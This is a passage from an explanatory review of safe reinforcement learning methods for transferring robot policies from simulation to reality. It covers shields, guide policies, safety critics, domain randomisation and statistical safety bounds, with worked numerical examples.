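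This is a good argument for requiring a model, but the model could still be wrong. Suppose the designer overlooked a safety cost of 0.05 for action b in the six-state example. The abstract policy takes b nine times out of ten, so its true expected cost would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. AlwaysSafe would never correct this error, because it calculates safety costs from the supplied model and not from the costs the agent incurs.

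Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with one kind of error, in the transition probabilities. A designer could estimate these from data, but a robot that has passed the stairs ten times without falling would then have an estimated risk of zero. They replace each estimate with a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence, and the shield assumes the worst value in the range. After N passes without a fall, the range for the risk of falling runs from 0 to

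1 − (τ/2)^(1/N),

where τ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. With τ = 0.05, the upper end is 0.31 after ten passes and 0.036 after 100. It takes about 370 passes without a fall to bring it down to 0.01. A shield relies on many such ranges at once. If there are 1,000 and all of them must hold together with 95 per cent confidence, τ has to be 0.00005 for each, and the number of passes rises to about 1,050.

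The shield also keeps a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the worst-case risk of passing the stairs is 0.04. The shield allows the pass, but the budget v that remains afterwards must satisfy

0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × v ≤ 0.05,

so v is at most about 0.0104. The robot may then choose a second pass with a probability of no more than about a quarter, provided that it has a risk-free alternative. A shield that compared each action separately with a threshold of 0.05 would let the robot pass the stairs as often as it liked. At a risk of 0.04 each time, it would have a 56 per cent chance of falling at least once in 20 passes.

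Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, any policy the shield allows keeps the total probability of a violation within the limit during and after training. They also prove that the agent loses little or no reward by using the shield, compared with the best policy that is safe for every value in the ranges. The second result holds if the abstraction merges no states, but it can fail if merged states differ in ways the shield cannot observe.

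An outcome that has never appeared in the data may still be possible, no matter how much data there is. The method therefore assumes either that the designer knows which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has a probability above a known minimum. Under the second assumption, a danger that has not appeared after enough samples is very unlikely to exist.

The shields were tested on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the method could build them. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave probability ranges so wide that no shield could meet the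 requirement. With somewhat more data, the robust shields were overcautious and lost reward, but with large samples they came close to a shield built from the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 test runs, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to detect a small excess of violations.

The samples came from a simulator, which for this purpose only has to represent the safety abstraction. The method therefore suits a reduced environment, where trying every action in every state does no harm. But the ranges then describe the simulator, so they account for having too few samples but not for differences between the simulator and the real machine.

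### A corrective controller at the boundary

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich correct the safety model with results from the full system while the agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Zhou, 2022) pairs the learning policy with a conventional corrective controller, which is meant to return the machine to a safe state such as hovering. The safe region is the set of states from which the corrective controller succeeds. A supervisor lets the policy act freely inside this region and switches to the corrective controller at the boundary.

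Nobody can calculate the exact safe region of a machine with many variables, so Zhou starts from the safe region of a simplified physical model. This estimate can be wrong in either direction:

- The limits of the machine's motors may prevent it from following a recovery that works in the simplified model.
- The machine may be able to recover in ways that the simplified model does not include, so some states that look unsafe are safe.
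- Several full states share one simplified state, and the corrective controller may succeed from some of them and fail from others.

Zhou therefore gives each cell of the simplified state space a probability of being safe, and updates it after every attempted recovery. In one example in the dissertation, a cell starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.59 after one success and one failure. The supervisor hands over when the estimated probability falls to a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold makes it hand over earlier. As results accumulate, they affect the estimate more than the simplified model does.

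The main test used a small quadcopter that learned to fly forward by setting the speeds of its four motors. The simplified state contained only the aircraft's roll and pitch rates. In simulation, without a supervisor, the corrective controller took over only when the aircraft had dropped too low, and it succeeded in 25 per cent of its attempts. With the supervisor, it succeeded in 53 per cent at a threshold of 0.2, 77 per cent at 0.5 and 91 per cent at 0.8. A supervisor that learned from recovery attempts alone, with a threshold of 0.5, reached 58 per cent. The simplified model was therefore useful despite being crude, mostly because it gave the supervisor reasonable estimates early in training, when there were few results to learn from.

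On a physical quadcopter with a threshold of 0.5, the corrective controller succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts. This is not directly comparable with the 77 per cent in simulation, because the radio link was too slow for the policy to control the motors. The policy instead chose tilt angles and thrust for an onboard controller to follow, an arrangement Zhou describes as generally safer. In a simulated test with a humanoid robot, where the simplified model was an inverted pendulum, the success rate was 79 per cent.

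About one recovery in nine still failed on the physical quadcopter. These failures were part of the method, because the supervisor finds the boundary of the safe region by enlarging its estimate until recoveries begin to fail. Zhou therefore limits the method to machines that can tolerate a reasonable number of failures.

The choice of simplified variables also limits how well the supervisor can perform. Using only two turning rates, it could not distinguish some of the states that led to crashes from those that did not, and Zhou suggests adding the tilt angles. In *Learning a Low-Dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021) use a program to find the variables. They simulate the corrective controller from 10,000 starting states and record each path and whether the aircraft recovered. An algorithm then gives each starting state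 two coordinates, so that states with similar paths and the same outcome lie close together, and a neural network learns to compute the coordinates of any new state.

They compared this map with a hand-picked pair of variables, the aircraft's forward and sideways velocities. Both separated safe from unsafe states reasonably well when the aircraft stayed near level flight. Over the full range of tilts and turning rates, the learned map still separated them, but the hand-picked variables left many cells with a safety estimate near 0.5, which gives a supervisor almost no guidance. The "real" quadcopter was a second simulation with a lighter aircraft and weaker motors, so the comparison covers only a mild mismatch between the model and the aircraft.

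### What restriction costs

A shield that blocks safe actions can keep the agent from learning its task well. Brorholt and colleagues measured this with the satellite, which earned rewards by flying to targets. When it learned in the original coordinates without a shield, it scored 1.12. A shield computed in those coordinates lowered the score to 0.79, partly because it blocked a wide safe area around the central obstacle. A shield computed in the new coordinates fitted the obstacle tightly, and the score rose to 1.50. The first shield used more than six times as many cells as the second, so a more detailed model can still be more restrictive.

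In Zhou's simulations, the most cautious threshold prevented the most failures but could reduce how well the quadcopter finally flew. The agent also can never practise anything from which the corrective controller could not recover. The humanoid's controller could take only one step to regain balance, which ruled out much of what a good walking policy would need.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the excess caution to the effort of computing shields offline in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. This effort grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables, so designers of large systems use coarse abstractions, which can make a shield too restrictive. They instead compute the shield while the agent acts. For example, while a service robot drives down a corridor, a program checks only the actions available at the next junction.

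The shield estimates each action's probability of causing a violation within the next k steps and compares it with that of the safest available action. If every action is risky, it still allows the least risky one, so the agent never gets stuck. But because the shield looks only k steps ahead, the agent can still reach a state where every action is dangerous. The method also has no guaranteed limit on computing time, so it suits only agents that can safely wait for an answer.

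Könighofer and colleagues tested the shield on a two-player version of Snake. Agents performed better during training with the shield than without it. But when the shield was removed after training, the policies learned under it were in most experiments less safe than those of agents that had never had one. An agent whose dangerous actions are always blocked never experiences their consequences, so it may come to rate them as good choices. Penalizing the agent for each blocked action did not solve the problem. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs it after training, which means the agent still depends on the accuracy of the reduced model.

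## Using a policy trained in the simple environment as a guide or warning signal

Designers must supply a model of the danger to compute a shield. An agent that has only practised in a simple environment has no such model, but it has learned a cautious policy or an estimate of how dangerous each action is. Designers can use either one to protect a second agent while it learns the real task. This requires less prior knowledge than a shield but gives weaker guarantees.

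### A guide that explores without a task

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) presents the Safe Guide method, in which one agent learns to move around safely and then supervises another. All three people who wrote *AlwaysSafe* also co-wrote this paper. The method has four steps.

1. Train the guide. In the reduced environment, the guide receives safety costs but no reward for any task. It could avoid all cost by standing still, so it earns a reward for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions.
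2. Map the states. A state of the full environment has a part x_c that matters for safety and a part x_r that concerns the goal. The projection drops the second part, so φ([x_c, x_r]) = x_c. The guide can then act in the full environment without knowing that there is a goal.
3. Share control. A new agent, the student, starts each run. After the first unsafe event, the guide takes over until the run ends.
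4. Imitate. The student's reward includes an extra term, β log π_guide(a|φ(s)), which penalises actions the guide would rarely take. The weight β rises while the student's safety cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the guide would take an action with probability 0.01, whose natural logarithm is −4.6. The student's penalty for taking that action is 4.6 when β is 1, but only 0.46 when β is 0.1. As the student becomes reliable, β falls, so the student is penalized less for departing from the guide and can learn behavior that the guide never learned.

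Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the reduced environment is also safe in the full one, under three conditions. Both environments must have the same actions, the guide's cost limit must be no higher than the student's, and merged states must have the same expected safety cost for every action under every policy. The proof needs the third condition only for policies that ignore the goal, as the guide does. The condition fails for other policies, even in the paper's own tests. For example, a student could drive into a hazard only when the goal is on its left, so two states that differ only in the position of the goal would have different costs.

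The theorem covers only the guide, but in practice the student causes the first unsafe event in any run that has one. If the guide keeps the expected number of unsafe events within d from wherever it takes over, the expected number for the whole run can reach d + 1. Training the guide to a limit of d − 1 would remove the excess. A harder problem is that the guide may take over in a state it never encountered in training, such as a skid towards a hazard at a speed its own actions would not have produced. The method therefore suits limits that allow several unsafe events per run, but not dangers where a single event is unacceptable.

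The tests used three tasks from Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal. In the easiest, one hazard and the goal stayed in place. In the second, the goal moved between runs, while four hazards and four vases did not. In the hardest, the goal, eight hazards and a vase all moved. The limits on safety cost were 5, 8 and 25, and each experiment had ten training runs.

Only the Safe Guide and EGPO stayed within the limits throughout training. EGPO had help from an expert policy already trained on the actual task, and its student never became safe enough to act without the expert. Two standard algorithms that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early in the two easier tasks and never got below it in the hardest. Two other baselines started from a policy trained in advance to explore safely and continued training it on the task. This clearly helped in only one case, in the easiest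 task, and sometimes made results worse.

Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. When the student collected all the data, it broke the limit early in training but ended up safe. When the guide collected it all, training was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. A fixed or steadily declining imitation weight was equally safe but slowed learning. A guide rewarded only for varied actions was also safe, but it stayed in a small area and its student needed more practice. Sharing control therefore seems to keep training safe, while imitation seems mainly to speed up learning.

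One alternative handed control from the guide to the student on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether the student had just got into trouble. It exceeded the limit in the two harder tasks.

These results don't count the guide's own accidents, which happened where they did no harm. The guide also trained in the same simulator as the student, with the same hazards, so the robot's movement dynamics were the same for both.

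### An adaptive teacher on the highway

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to a simulated car that changes lanes in traffic. The teacher learns on a simpler highway, where it earns a reward only for moving. The safety cost rises as the time gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds. When the cost exceeds a threshold τ, the teacher drives for the rest of the run.

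The threshold changes after each round of training:

new τ = τ + 0.5 (r* − r̂), kept between 0 and a maximum,

where r̂ is the share of recent steps that the teacher controlled and r* is a target share. The best target in their tests was 0.05. If the teacher controlled 25 per cent of recent steps, τ falls by 0.1 and the teacher steps in sooner. If it controlled 1 per cent, τ rises by 0.02. This rule reinforces itself, because a higher threshold also reduces the number of takeovers, which raises the threshold again. A falling takeover rate is therefore not good evidence that the student has become safer.

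After training, the student crashed in 1 to 2 per cent of test runs, depending on traffic density, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian, which learned without a teacher. On average, the student also had 83 per cent less safety cost than PPO-Lagrangian and drove 6.9 per cent faster. In medium traffic, the teacher alone also crashed in 1 per cent of runs, but it drove at 18.8 metres per second, compared with the student's 21.8. When a fixed takeover rule replaced the adaptive one, the student's crash rate in medium traffic rose from 1 to 6 per cent.

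The results were worse in traffic recorded on a real US highway. The student crashed in 9 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for a policy that continued the teacher's training and 15 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian, so adaptive guidance lost most of its advantage over continued training. One possible reason is that the recorded cars follow their original paths and, unlike the simulated ones, cannot brake for the agent. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the reward can differ from the teacher's while the teacher and student share control, but they acknowledge that it does not guarantee the safety limit will be met.

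### From walls to poles and people

Continued training without a second agent worked better in an earlier experiment, with one striking failure. *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Knight and Achiam, 2020) trained simulated robots to travel down a cluttered hallway using a depth camera. In the low-stakes hallway, the obstacles were walls that shifted slightly between runs. In the high-stakes versions, they were either poles or simulated people who followed recordings of human motion. One robot, Point, could steer directly, while the four-legged Doggo also had to learn to walk. The cost limit was 0.01 per step, or 10 for a run of 1,000 steps.

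| Robot and obstacles | Reward: trained there from scratch | Cost: trained there from scratch | Reward: trained on walls only | Cost: trained on walls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1,000 |
| Point, people | 1,040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

Three of the four policies trained only on walls stayed below the limit from the start. When Doggo continued training in the high-stakes hallways, it incurred far less safety cost than agents trained there from scratch and performed about as well.

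Point's cost of 1,000 among the poles is what a robot would get by touching a pole at every step. Point had never seen a round object, and Knight and Achiam note that a transferred agent can get stuck between poles. Learning to avoid walls had not taught it to avoid obstacles in general. Agents in the first hallway had learned to step back after touching something, but that habit evidently did not free Point.

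The low costs among people are less reassuring than they look. Only the first contact with each person counted, because a person could fall on the robot, so a robot stuck against someone's legs would have incurred almost no further cost.

### A critic that vetoes risky actions

An estimate of danger can be separated from the task more easily than a policy can. In Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, the estimate comes from a safety critic, a neural network that learns in a first environment how likely each action is to end in failure. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

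Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ],

where a′ is the policy's next action and γ_safe is the critic's own discount factor. While the agent learns a new task, the critic vetoes every action whose estimate is above a threshold ε. If it would veto all the actions on offer, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

Early in training the agent is reckless, so even careful steps tend to be followed soon by a fall, and a critic trained on all those runs would rate careful steps as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic mostly on recent runs in which it was already vetoing actions. In the first environment, the agent also prefers actions just below the threshold, which helps the critic find the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

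The discount factor limits how far ahead the critic can warn of a fall. With the default γ_safe = 0.7, an action that makes a fall certain n steps later gets an estimate of 0.7ⁿ, which is 0.12 for six steps and 0.08 for seven. The default threshold was ε = 0.1, so the critic would allow the action when the fall is seven steps away. A machine that needs longer than that to stop would get the warning too late.

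In one test, a simulated four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to walk at 0.4. With the critic, it fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster gait, and without it, about three times as often. In another test, a robot hand that had practised quarter turns of a cube learned to turn it 45 degrees further. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but it became better at the task without a critic.

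### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a safety critic has rated 1,000 actions that a delivery robot might take near a staircase, and each rating is close to the true risk.

| Critic's estimate | Actions that would cause a fall | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 8 | 792 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 10 | 90 |
| Above 0.2 | 50 | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the critic misses 18 dangerous actions and vetoes 50 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduces the misses to 8 but raises the needless vetoes to 140. Preventing each additional fall therefore means vetoing nine more harmless actions, which is worthwhile if a veto only means a detour, but may not be if the vetoes keep the robot from learning its route. Srinivasan and colleagues saw the same tradeoff in a simulation with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, where the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and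 crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

Suppose the second building has a wet patch that the critic's inputs do not show, and 40 of the 792 low-rated actions that were previously harmless now lead onto it and end in a fall. The ratings stay the same, so the misses rise to 58 with the higher threshold and 48 with the lower one. Lowering the threshold further would help only by vetoing nearly every action.

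A warning can carry over well to a new environment if it depends on the right features. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained a classifier in a 10-by-10 grid to recognise states from which the agent might hit a moving obstacle within two steps. Its inputs were the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and obstacle faced, so it did not depend on the layout of the grid. In three new 15-by-15 grids, a hand-written policy took over at each warning and either waited or moved out of the obstacle's path. With Q-learning, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 28.7 to 6.2 per cent in the first grid, from 14.8 to 3.2 in the second and from 12.9 to 4.8 in the third. Some of the improvement may have come from waiting, an action the ordinary agent did not have.

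The classifier was right about 92 per cent of the time, but that figure does not separate missed dangers from false alarms. Entezami and colleagues advise against relying on the classifier alone in sensitive fields such as medicine.

### GenSafe: estimating danger in a reduced state space

These critics and classifiers need a first environment to learn in. *GenSafe* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a reduced model while the agent learns in the full environment, to estimate danger early, when there is too little data to train a neural network well. In a task where a robot has to press buttons, it builds the model as follows.

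1. The agent acts for 20,000 steps. An algorithm called t-SNE then places the recorded states, each made up of 76 numbers, on a flat map where similar states lie close together. A neural network learns to place new states on the same map.
2. A second program divides the map into 100 regions, which become the reduced states. It also divides the possible actions into a grid of cells.
3. For each region and action cell, the program averages the recorded safety costs and counts where the agent went next. Combinations that the agent has never tried get a preset cost, about half the maximum.
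4. From these tables and the policy's recent choices, the program calculates the expected future cost of each region.
5. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the program looks for the nearest one whose immediate cost and expected total cost are both within set limits.

Zhou and colleagues recommend setting the limit on immediate cost below the preset cost, which discourages the agent from trying unknown actions. The corrections stop once a neural network can predict the safety cost accurately enough.

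GenSafe was added to four safe-learning algorithms, and each combination was trained five times on each of eight simulated tasks. Over the first 30 rounds of 20,000 steps, GenSafe reduced violations for every algorithm on every task. Rewards rose more slowly but ended at a similar level. Replacing the tables with a simple neural network improved safety very little, which suggests that the improvement came from the small number of reduced states.

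The map groups similar states into regions regardless of their safety costs, so averaging within a region can hide a rare dangerous state. The agent also spends its first 20,000 steps without GenSafe's protection, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it has to enter unsafe regions before it can learn to avoid them.

### What the environments must have in common

| Method | What protects the learner | What has to hold |
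|---|---|---|
| Safe Guide | A cautious policy | The actions are the same, and dropped variables do not affect the guide's safety cost |
| Highway teacher | A cautious policy and a cost threshold | The teacher's reactions still work in the new traffic, and the cost reflects the danger |
| Walls to poles or people | The agent's own earlier training | Obstacles look and behave enough like the earlier ones |
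| Safety critic | An estimate of future failure | The first environment covers every situation the agent will meet, with similar risks |
| Grid classifier | A warning and a hand-written response | Obstacles move in the same way, and the response is safe |
| GenSafe | A table of average costs | States that look alike have similar safety costs |

None of these conditions holds for a new kind of hazard. A guide or critic trained on dry floors has a blind spot for the wet patch, much as the driving agent had for ambulances. If its inputs do not show the water, it allows the same step whether the floor is wet or dry.

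Better sensors alone do not solve the problem. Point's camera captured the poles, but its training had not connected round objects with danger. The proof for the safety critic excludes such cases by assuming that the critic's training data cover every state and action the agent will later meet. Srinivasan and colleagues leave unfamiliar inputs to future work. Tests before deployment can reveal a new hazard only if they include it.

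Handing control to the teacher after a safety cost does not solve the problem either, because the cost function has to detect the hazard first. In the highway experiments, the cost depended only on the distance to other vehicles, so debris on the road would never have triggered a handover.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) proves that a policy can adapt to an environment with different dynamics and remain safe on its original task, provided the changes stay within a set of policies that are all safe on that task. A robot trained this way would still avoid the stairs in the first building after learning to navigate the second, but the proof does not cover its safety on the second building's wet floor.

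## Preparing and testing a policy before its first real action

A guide or a warning signal helps only once the robot is acting in the new environment. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) pointed out that research on transferring policies had mostly tried to reduce the practice each new environment requires, and had not examined what can go wrong when a policy first runs there, before it has adapted. Engineers can prepare a policy during training for differences between the simulator and the real machine, and test it before letting it act.

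### Training in many versions of the simulator

Domain randomisation trains one policy in many versions of a simulator, each with its own values for quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength. The designer chooses the ranges in the hope that the real machine falls somewhere inside them. For a CMDP, the aim becomes:

maximise the average of J(π) over all versions, subject to the average of J_c(π) over all versions ≤ d.

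This average can hide a dangerous version, as it did with the loaded delivery robot. If only one of ten simulated floors is slippery, a policy can meet the limit on average and still far exceed it in a real building with a slippery floor.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which randomisation fails even though every simulator is nearly right. The agent makes one choice, which leads either to a harmless state or to a state where every later step earns a reward of 1 and has a safety cost of 1. Suppose action A leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 in every simulator and 0.60 in reality, while action B leads there with probability 0.50 in the simulators and 0.55 in reality. With γ = 0.9, reaching the costly state adds 9 to the discounted cost. If the limit is 4.95, action A exactly meets it in simulation and earns more reward than B, so the agent chooses A.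 But A's real cost is 5.4, and only B is safe. No reweighting of the simulators would lead the agent to choose B, because they all underestimate the probability of reaching the costly state.

Wider ranges did not solve the problem in practice either. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still exceeded the safety limit when moved to a more realistic simulator.

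### Adding a cost where the simulators disagree

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation but makes the agent wary of situations in which the simulators give different predictions. At each training step, n randomised simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. The program then adds a penalty to the safety cost:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

Here v(s, a) is the variance of the n predictions, summed over the state variables, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose four simulators predict how far along a corridor the delivery robot will be after its next move. On a straight stretch they predict 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00 metres, with a variance of 0.00005. In a fast turn they predict 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.4 metres, with a variance of 0.1. If λ is 2, the turn has an extra safety cost of 0.2, even if no simulated robot falls there. Measuring the same positions in centimetres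 would multiply this variance by 10,000 and make other variables count for less.

The guarantee starts from a bound on the real safety cost of any policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L is the most that the expected future safety cost can change when the state changes by one unit. If the penalty is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest distance for every state and action, a policy that meets the limit with the penalty included also meets it on the real machine.

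Nobody can calculate that distance without data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses v in its place. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance is at most

C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where ε limits how far the real machine, and each individual simulator, may differ from the average of the simulators. The last two terms shrink as the number of simulators grows, but the term with ε does not. The designer has to choose λ large enough to cover it without knowing how large it is.

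A variable missing from every simulator is part of ε and need not affect v. If no simulator includes water, they may all predict that the robot will stop within 50 centimetres, so v is close to zero and the agent can brake late without extra penalty. On a wet floor, the robot might slide 150 centimetres. Adding more simulators would not help, because they would also leave out water. The proof assumes that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount, but ordinary sensor noise unrelated to water could produce that difference. Randomising the wrong feature has the same weakness. For example, practice among shifting walls did not prepare one of Knight and Achiam's robots for poles.

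Leaving something out of the training simulators does less harm if its effects are strongest where those simulators already disagree. In the simulated race-car task, the training simulators left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them and modelled the motor in detail. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit, possibly because tyre slip and errors in the throttle setting both matter most at high speed. In five other simulated tasks, the tests varied quantities that training had held fixed, such as friction or the length of a pole, and SPiDR met the limit in all of them.

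As and colleagues also ran their policies on two physical machines, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car had a safety cost for hitting obstacles and for leaving the arena, and the Go1 had a cost of 1 whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both machines, while SPiDR met them on both. The cautious policies also performed better on the car, because the others tended to overshoot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR's policies completed every trial without falling.

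A simpler precaution is to train with a stricter cost limit. On the race car, As and colleagues tried limits as low as zero, but the real car still exceeded its actual limit. A stricter limit adds the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR adds it mainly where the predictions diverge.

The weight λ came partly from real trials. The recommended procedure starts with a λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary safety cost. Engineers then run the policy on the real machine and lower λ until the measured cost comes close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, the first deployment is safe and the later ones only improve performance. But whether it is large enough depends on what the designer already knows about the simulator's errors.

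### Practising with disturbed actions

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply a similar precaution to the Safe Guide method. The original guarantee for a guide requires the real environment to have the same safety-related dynamics as the one it trained in. Zubia and colleagues prepare the guide for different dynamics by disturbing its actions while it trains. If the guide chooses an action, the simulator carries out a mixture:

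(1 − α) × the guide's action + α × a disturbance

The disturbance is either random noise or chosen by an adversary that learns to cause as much safety cost as possible. A heavier robot or a more slippery floor also changes what an action achieves, so a guide that copes with disturbed actions may cope with those changes too. A third version rewards the guide for keeping its actions varied.

They prove that for any bounded set of possible real dynamics, there is a distance δ such that a guide is safe in the real environment if it is safe under all dynamics within δ of its training environment. The proof sets δ to the largest distance between the training dynamics and any of the possible real dynamics, so it gives no way to find δ without knowing what the possible real dynamics are. It also does not establish which α produces a guide that is safe out to that distance, or whether such a guide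 exists.

Zubia and colleagues ran the tests on three simulated navigation tasks, varying the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values in 64 combinations. The table shows the guides' safety costs without noise and with random noise at α = 0.29.

| Task | Cost limit | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, with noise | Average cost, no noise | Average cost, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
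| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 | 316.7 | 0.1 |
| Five moving hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 | 268.6 | 18.1 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 | 89.3 | 168.2 |

Training with noise made the guide safe in the easiest task and much safer, though still over the limit, in the second task. In the hardest task, the guide trained with noise did worse than the one trained without it, and no guide stayed within the limit even on average, whichever disturbance it had trained with. These figures come from a single batch of guides, and Zubia and colleagues warn against using them to compare values of α.

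The researchers then had the noise-trained guide from the second task supervise a student on a robot with one and a half times the mass and half the friction. Training was almost fully safe from the first round, and the student earned more reward early on than a student with an ordinary guide. But a guide that is safe on its own does not always make a good supervisor. One guide with low costs in its own task gave its student very little protection under the worst dynamics.

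### Rehearsing in a more detailed simulator

After training, engineers can test the policy in a second simulator that includes details the first left out. The race car's policies learned with a simple steering model and then ran in a simulator that included tyre forces. Those trained with ordinary domain randomisation exceeded the limit there and later on the real car, so the test correctly predicted the failure. When a policy fails such a test, engineers can look for the cause before they repair the policy.

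A successful rehearsal is weaker evidence. As with the quadrotor's 100 test flights, a series of successes cannot rule out rare failures, and it shows only how the policy behaves in the second simulator. Testing many policies weakens the evidence further. If engineers test 20 unsafe policies and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent in a simple simulator and then in more realistic settings, called the "lab", before it acts in the real world. The agent learns two policies, a task policy trained to reach a goal and a backup policy trained only to avoid failure. When the task policy proposes an action that looks likely to end in failure, the backup policy acts in its place, which limits the number of failures in the lab.

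The lab stage also produces a bound on failure in environments the robot has not seen. Instead of a single policy, training produces a distribution P over policies, from which the robot draws one at random. The bound comes from a branch of statistics called PAC-Bayes. In its standard form, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in the lab + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

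N is the number of lab environments, and P₀ is the distribution before the lab stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P from P₀. The more the policies have adapted to the particular lab environments, the less reliably their results there predict their performance in other environments.

Suppose the robot fails in 5 per cent of 1,000 lab environments, the divergence is 10 and δ is 0.01. The square-root term is about 0.10, so the bound on failure in new environments is 15 per cent. With 100 lab environments it would be 35 per cent. The bound holds only if the new environments come from the same distribution as those in the lab. If the lab contains simulated offices and the robot goes to work in a real one, the bound does not cover the difference in physics. The approach has achieved strong results on real robots, according to As and colleagues, but they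 consider the resources needed to run the intermediate simulator a drawback.

### Choosing among policies by cautious trials

Some differences between a simulation and a real robot appear only on the real robot. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) prepares a large collection of policies in simulation, then uses trials on the robot to find one that works. Each policy leads to a different outcome, such as a different resting place for a hockey puck. *SafeAPT* runs every policy under many simulated conditions and records its worst safety score. When two policies lead to nearly the same outcome, it keeps the safer one.

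On the real robot, a statistical model predicts each policy's safety score, starting from the simulated score and correcting it after every trial. The robot may try a policy only if

μ − κσ ≥ the safety limit,

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ sets the degree of caution. Among the permitted policies, it tries the one expected to improve the reward most. Suppose a policy has a predicted score of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.10, the limit is 0.65 and κ is 2. The lower bound is 0.60, so the robot may not try it. If trials of similar policies confirm the prediction and halve the uncertainty, the bound rises to 0.70 and the policy becomes available.

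Kaushik and colleagues report that the robot found good policies within minutes while reducing safety violations. To do this, it ran policies whose safety was still uncertain. Before the first trial, the predictions depend entirely on the simulator.

### Estimating a policy's safety cost without running it

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) present Dejavu, a method for testing a new policy without running it. They assume that a safe policy, the baseline, is already running in the real environment. The new policy, the candidate, comes from simulation. Dejavu estimates the candidate's safety cost from recordings of the baseline through importance weighting, which gives more weight to runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce.

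If π is the baseline and π̃ the candidate, the weight at step t is

ρₜ = [π̃(a₀|s₀)/π(a₀|s₀)] × [π̃(a₁|s₁)/π(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π̃(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ)],

and the weighted cost of a run is

ρ₀c₀ + γρ₁c₁ + γ²ρ₂c₂ + …

The average of this weighted safety cost over the baseline's runs equals the candidate's expected safety cost. Suppose the baseline takes a short cut past the stairs on 10 per cent of its runs, the candidate would take it on 30 per cent, and the short cut has a safety cost of 1 while other routes have none. The baseline's average safety cost is 0.1. Weighting each short-cut run by 0.3/0.1 = 3 raises the average to 0.3, which is the candidate's expected safety cost.

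Transition probabilities cancel out of the formula because the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. An inaccurate simulator may produce poor candidate policies, but it does not bias the estimate.

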